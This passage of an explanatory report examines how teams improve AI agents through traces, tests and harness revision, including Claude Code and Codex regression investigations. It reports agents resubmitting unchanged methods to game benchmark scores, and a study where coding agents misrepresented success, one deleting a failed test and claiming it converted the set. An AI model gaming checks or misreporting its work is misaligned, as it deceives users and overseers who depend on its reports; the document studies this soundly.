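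Models can also fix another model's failures by retraining it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes and scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers tried. That comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning method was the best of about 150.

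All ten problems already had benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark, so they still cannot address new or rare failures. The same limit applies to the refund agent. Before anyone complained about the headphones, no test contained a lost refund, so nothing would have led a model revising the harness to add a ledger check.

### Tuning to the test

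If a team keeps changing an agent until it passes the same tests, the changes may work only on those tests. *Vestrum* (2026) notes that when there are only a few development tasks, the easiest way to raise the score is to copy their answers, names or file paths into the harness. If the shop told its agent to check the ledger only for headphone orders, the agent would pass the lost-refund test, but customers who bought shoes would still be unprotected.

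Lin and colleagues measured the gain from 69.7% to 77.0% on the same 89 tasks they used to revise the harness. On 500 bug-fixing tasks from another benchmark, the finished harness solved 75.6% and the original solved 75.2%. The difference is only two tasks, though the new harness also used 12% fewer tokens.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Lin and colleagues' method using separate tasks for tuning and testing. They revised the harness on 45 tasks from an updated version of the benchmark, used ten others to choose the best revision, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after revision.

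They interpret this as severe overfitting, but their results are too noisy to establish that. When they tuned and tested on the same tasks, the method raised average success by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. The unrevised harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one comparison and 56.9% in another, a 2.5-point difference, which is larger than that gain. They also allowed five rounds instead of ten. The result is still good reason to doubt that the method produces large general improvements on these tasks.

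Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that using the same computation for several attempts at each task worked better than revising the harness. Five independent attempts solved 82.0% of tasks when the benchmark's tests were available to pick a successful one. Making several attempts helps with code but not with refunds, where the first attempt has to be right.

Other results on unseen tasks are better. *Vestrum* reports gains in all five settings with harnesses frozen before testing, and Wang, Shi and colleagues' gains on ScienceWorld are far too large to be noise. Their gains were probably so large partly because their agents started with low scores and a much stronger model revised them. Some edits added task knowledge that the stronger model may already have had, such as how to grow plants in the simulation. By contrast, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used the same model to do the tasks and revise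 the harness, and Terminal-Bench left less room to improve.

They did find large gains on long games, where a model revised the harness separately for each game. On one set of games, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. This shows that revision can help an agent adapt to a particular game, but the researchers didn't test whether a harness revised for one game helped with another.

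The usual remedy is to hold back some tasks and never use them to guide a fix. Once an engineer has read a held-out failure and changed the agent in response, that task becomes a tuning task and the team needs a new held-out task. Tuning on several benchmarks also helps. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that methods tuned this way generalised, while those tuned on a single benchmark didn't.

Repeated testing can also reward luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. An engineer can do the same by rerunning a release gate until a version passes. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing each run, allowing up to five runs gives it a 67% chance of passing at least once. The team should set the number of runs before it sees the first result.

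### Fixes that break something else

The ledger check fixed one problem but caused another with store credit. Lin and colleagues measured how well a model predicts this kind of damage by comparing its forecasts with the results of the next round.

| Change in the next round | Share the model predicted | Share random guesses would have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that started to pass | 51.4% | 10.6% |
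| Tasks that started to fail | 11.1% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.4 was fairly good at predicting what an edit would repair, but it missed about eight in nine of the tasks that then broke. This suggests a weakness in *Trace-to-Architecture*, where the developing agent chooses which successful tasks to protect based on what the edit might affect. Claude Opus 5 may predict damage better than GPT-5.4 did, but rerunning the whole suite removes the need to rely on its predictions.

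Good changes can also interfere with each other. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the agent solved 63.3% of the hardest tasks when they added only the revised memory to the original harness, but 53.3% with the full set of revisions. The researchers found that several components were making the agent repeat the same final checks, which used up its limited time. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports a related problem called harness-induced forgetting, in which agents lose earlier abilities as their harnesses gain tools, skills or other agents.

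**A new failure after a fix isn't always caused by the fix.** Wang, Shi and colleagues followed 384 tasks in which an agent had failed because it couldn't write or run calls to other applications correctly. With the final harness, the agent succeeded at 216 and still had the original problem in 18. In the other 150, it got further and then made a different mistake, such as changing the wrong item. The first failure had probably been hiding many of these later mistakes. Similarly, once the refund agent starts reading the ledger, the shop may discover that the agent sometimes reads the wrong line.

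A gate based on the average score can also approve a harmful change. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' study, one competing method raised an agent's average score on ScienceWorld from 23.1 to 29.5, but the agent's rate of fatal failures also rose, from 27.9% to 30.3%. The separate limit on the worst violations, suggested earlier, therefore belongs in the release gate.

### When one model fills every role

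Suppose a model writes the lost-refund test and, like the original agent, treats "success" from the payment tool as proof of payment. The test's grader therefore checks that the tool returned "success". A second copy of the model proposes instructing the agent to read the tool's result carefully before replying. The test passes and a third copy judges the new conversations clear and accurate, although the customer still hasn't received the refund.

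Some published systems use the same model to do the work and to check it, so the model can miss problems in its own work. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to do the tasks, diagnose the failures and write the fixes, although the benchmark's own tests decided what counted as success. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 5 writes the conditions for accepting its own edits and judges whether it has met them, without a researcher's review. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to confirm suspected cheating. If it overlooks some kinds of cheating in its own work, the true rate of cheating is higher than the reported 2.4%.

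Wang, Zhu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much outside checks help. When models revised the harness without access to the benchmark's tests, the average success rate fell slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With the tests, the average rose by about two points. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared blind spots. The models with tests had more information, and the researchers could use the test results to pick the best of five harnesses, while without tests they had to take the last one. A direct measurement would compare fixes judged by the model that wrote them with fixes judged by a different model, using human labels to decide which fixes were right.

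Those labels are also the best remedy. Someone who knows the refund process should approve what counts as success and label a random sample of live conversations without seeing the model's verdict. The ledger is an even better check where it applies, because its entries don't depend on any model's reading of the conversation. A judge model from another company may help, but it could easily make the same mistake about what counts as success.

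### Where to start and how many teams have started

Advice differs on whether to begin with traces or tests. LangChain advises teams to trace one live agent before writing new tests, because the first bad trace gives them a realistic test case. Husain and Shankar similarly warn that many tools lead teams to use generic metrics before they have looked at their data. Mullen and Gunderman recommend that developers first use a new coding agent in their own work and postpone formal tests until it can handle routine tasks.

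Anthropic recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the agent has them, because two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing a test forces them to settle the difference. It also warns that teams which wait too long will have to work out what success means from a system already in use.

The two approaches are more similar than they sound. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find only by looking at what its agent did. For its own coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic relied on user feedback at first and added formal tests later. Mullen and Gunderman also start from a recent mistake. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, finds that guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain all recommend replaying traces, keeping test suites and limiting what agents can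 do while they run.

Before it builds the refund agent, the shop knows that the agent must verify customers and never pay twice, so it can write tests for those rules on the first day. It can write a test for an unexpected failure, such as the lost refund, only after someone finds or imagines that failure.

Tracing is more common than testing. In a survey by LangChain, which sells products for both, 89% of teams had observability for their agents, but only 52% ran offline tests, which use a fixed dataset before release, and 37% ran online tests, which score live conversations. People who answer a vendor's survey may well be unusually interested in its products, so the true figures could be lower.

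LangChain adds that roughly half of the teams with tracing have no repeatable way to judge their agents' behaviour. The three percentages don't establish this. If no team ran both offline and online tests, 89% would run one or the other. The estimate is right only if nearly every team with online tests also runs offline ones.

### Whether the whole loop raises reliability

No published experiment seems to have compared teams that use the full loop, from a live failure to a staged release, with similar teams that don't. The available comparisons cover only parts of the loop.

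The closest is an experiment in which Wang, Shi and colleagues changed only the instructions of an existing system for revising harnesses automatically. The new instructions required it to group and diagnose failures, protect successful tasks and check that each edit took effect. The starting harness, the available records and the limits on computation stayed the same. Over three attempts with each set of instructions, the average ScienceWorld score was 21.6 points higher with the new instructions (52.6, against about 31), and every attempt with them scored higher than every attempt with the original ones.

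This is good evidence that careful diagnosis and checking help a model revise an agent. The size of the gain is harder to generalise, because the unmodified system scored 66.6 in the paper's main comparison, where it started from a different harness. The researchers also tested each finished harness only once per task in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the agents became more consistent.

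Research on program repair offers related evidence about two parts of the loop, though it concerns ordinary programs rather than agents. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used models to fix faulty Python code with the help of records of what the code did when it ran. The full system solved 89.0% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 78.5% without the records and 84.6% without the ability to return to an earlier, better version. The same tests guided the repairs and scored them, so some of the repaired programs may be fitted to those tests.

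*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by scoring repaired programs on puzzle grids not used in the repair. Removing the trace of each program's logical steps lowered the success rate from 56.7% to 49.2% with one model and from 53.3% to 43.3% with another. Traces probably help less with agents, because a program's trace can show which step produced a wrong value, while an agent's trace doesn't show why the model chose one order over another.

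A proper test of the full loop would follow many live agents for several months, with some of their teams randomly assigned to use the loop. Researchers would then compare random samples of conversations from both groups, using records such as payment ledgers to decide which conversations had failed.

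## What failed releases show about the three methods together

Without such a trial, the best evidence about the whole loop comes from companies that already had traces and tests and still released a worse agent. The fullest account concerns Claude Code. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful and careless, and Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

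### A loss the tests had measured

Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen to some users. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent at that setting, but users had much shorter waits on most tasks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users.

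Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, with a notice at startup and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

Anthropic's evaluations produced evidence of the problem with Claude Code's effort setting before release, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. More tests of the same kind would only have confirmed a result it already had. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* is therefore wrong to conclude that internal tests caught none of the three problems behind the complaints.

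A small average loss can also hide a large loss on some tasks. Suppose medium effort makes no difference to 90% of tasks and lowers the success rate on the hardest 10% by 20 points. The average falls by two points, but a developer who works only on hard tasks sees the full 20-point drop. Anthropic hasn't published results by difficulty, so this may not be what happened. The number of people who stayed on medium was poor evidence that they liked it. Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box, but one user who replied to Cherny hadn't known about it until the output got much worse. That user had lost perhaps a day's work.

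### A fault in sessions left idle

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so its reasons for previous edits are available at each turn. The servers cache a processed copy of the prompt, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity, that copy is deleted and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make that reprocessing cheaper. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping it.

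Because of a bug, it dropped the reasoning on every later turn too. Each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning, so the agent kept working without its earlier reasons for what it had done. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. After the customer's lunch break, a refund agent with this bug would still see that it had picked the June order, but not why.

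The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. To catch the bug, a test had to leave a session idle for over an hour, or simulate that, and then run at least two more turns, because the designers intended the reasoning to be dropped on the first turn.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected message queues on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

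Some people work all day in idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine. He estimated that he spends more time prompting in them than in new ones.

Usage records may have contained an earlier warning. Dropping reasoning on every turn also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cache misses by session age might have shown the problem within days. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone was monitoring this.

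Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic already knew which changes to submit, has not reported how often the reviewer wrongly flags sound code, and released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug reached users.

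### A set of tests that was too narrow

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so before releasing it, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's standing prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. After Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran, it released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

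While investigating the earlier complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic does not report the number of tasks or the margin of error for the 3% drop, and it says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. A drop that small can easily occur by chance when someone tests many lines on many evaluations, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic was still right not to wait for stronger evidence, because removing one instruction has little downside.

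InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quotes phrases such as "short and concise", which are different from the word limits, so both accounts could be true.

### Why the complaints were hard to interpret

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes overlapped, which made this harder.

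| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March – 6 April | Lower effort and the caching fault |
| 7–9 April | The caching fault |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | The length limit |

A user who switched back to high effort on 30 March could still have hit the caching fault, and might reasonably have decided that effort wasn't the problem. Users who never left a session idle for an hour would have noticed nothing new that week. Together, their reports looked like a vague decline with no single cause. Anthropic published its explanation about seven weeks after the first change, and a consultant quoted by LeadDev remarked on the delay.

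### What one user's traces could show

Outsiders were investigating too. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from his own machine, covering 30 January to 1 April. Press reports credit Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, with publishing the analysis. Its most useful figures come from the recorded tool calls and the user's interruptions.

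| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the agent read a file, per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good evidence that the agent behaved differently in this user's sessions and that he had to correct it more often. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because his work had changed too. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects.

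The timing of Anthropic's three changes also doesn't fit the data very well. The number of reads per edit had already fallen to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, before Anthropic lowered the effort setting. The data include less than a week of the caching fault and end before Anthropic introduced the length limit. InfoQ therefore overstates the match when it says the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's causes.

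benvanik blamed shorter reasoning, and pointed out that Claude Code had started hiding the model's reasoning in early March, just as the problems became obvious. Cherny replied that the setting changed only the display. The model still reasoned, but the files on users' machines no longer contained the text.

To get round this, the analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a signature attached to each block. Where the text was visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. But McCanna points out that the reasoning text stored on a user's machine is only a summary. The correlation therefore shows that the signature tracks the stored text, but not how closely either tracks the model's actual reasoning.

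A script that caught the agent trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. Its author wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script wasn't yet running.

Cherny did agree that two changes could have reduced reasoning. One was the lower effort setting. The other came with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, when Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think at each turn. The second change fits the timing of the February decline much better than any of the three changes Anthropic later listed.

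Anthropic could test part of this against its own records. In a separate reply, bcherny described reading five transcripts that a user had submitted. The company's telemetry showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The agent had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested a setting that fixes the amount of reasoning in advance. One user said it made a huge difference, and another got similarly poor results with it. Five transcripts picked by a dissatisfied user can't establish the cause, and Anthropic's final account doesn't list this change as one, so the February decline remains unexplained.

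### Two earlier investigations

Anthropic had faced similar problems in 2025, though those faults were in the servers that run its models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an error on 5 August sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

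Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could discard the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the second fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic acted on part of the problem before it understood the rest. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice about 56.5 hours of poor responses from Opus 4.1, which Anthropic ended with a rollback on 28 August. Going by the dates in the later postmortem, the fault that produced the stray characters continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

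Users had been complaining since early August. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Traces provided limited help because privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

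Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. In 2026 it immediately ruled out the API and servers, perhaps partly because of that work. But a test that calls the API directly doesn't run Claude Code's harness, where all three of the 2026 problems were.

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the company's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace each complaint to the conversation's full path through OpenAI's systems, including the hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A small group spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

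They found several small faults and no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. Tests confirmed that performance fell each time Codex condensed a long conversation. A bug in how the system picked words made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Other suspected causes were harmless, including two extra line breaks in the prompt.

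The search still missed a problem that Fitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure in released versions since 1 October deleted settings that tell programs where to find their libraries. On some machines, this made the programs Codex started fall back to much slower versions without any error. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The deletion happened only in release builds and before Codex's logging started, so no trace recorded it. Fitch compared the settings inside and outside Codex and reported the cause on 8 January 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

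OpenAI's investigators had evaluated every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, where Fitch says the fault began. They found no regression, presumably because their test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. They had also seen Codex retrying tasks with increasingly long time limits. Slow libraries could have caused some of these retries, but neither account establishes a link.

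### Which evidence came first

| Problem | First evidence | What delayed action |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | Evaluation before release | Anthropic judged the loss acceptable |
| Caching fault | User complaints | Few tests used idle sessions, and experiments hid the fault |
| Length limit | Broader evaluation after release | The release tests were too narrow |
| Misrouted requests | User complaints | Insensitive tests, limited access to conversations, no link from complaints to releases |
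| Small Codex faults | User complaints | Complaints carried too little technical detail |
| Codex library fault | An outside user's investigation | The deletion ran before logging and affected only some machines |

Users did much of the failure discovery in these cases, though unintentionally. Traces were useful mostly afterwards, when engineers could use them to match a complaint with a version, a setting or a machine. Anthropic's records probably contained evidence of the caching fault from the first day, but nobody had a reason to look for it until people complained. Evaluation was useful once someone had a specific suspicion, as when Anthropic tested individual lines of its prompt.

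Both companies also found that their employees weren't using quite the same product as their customers. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup during its investigation, and Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. Anthropic's change would stop the internal queue experiment from getting in the way, but the display change also hid the caching fault in most command-line sessions of the public version. A test written for idle sessions would be a more dependable safeguard.

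Anthropic's other plans fit some of the failures better than others. It will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing prompt, which directly addresses the length limit. It also promises gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might trade intelligence for something else. That would cover the effort setting, although someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable. A change like the caching one might still be released without these precautions, because its designers meant it to save money without making the agent worse, and a team could easily classify a similar change the same way.

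### How far these cases go

Two companies supplied nearly all of this evidence, and both chose to publish it after public complaints. Their customers were mostly programmers, who keep logs, compare versions and write detailed bug reports, while the woman with the broken headphones can report only that her money hasn't arrived.

The cases also over-represent sudden declines, because people notice when a tool gets worse. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. If an agent has done this at the same rate since its release, users have no decline to notice.

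None of these companies has published a list of the bad releases that its tests stopped. Three harmful changes to Claude Code got past Anthropic's evaluations that spring, which is a fairly good record if the evaluations blocked 50 others but a poor one if they blocked only two.
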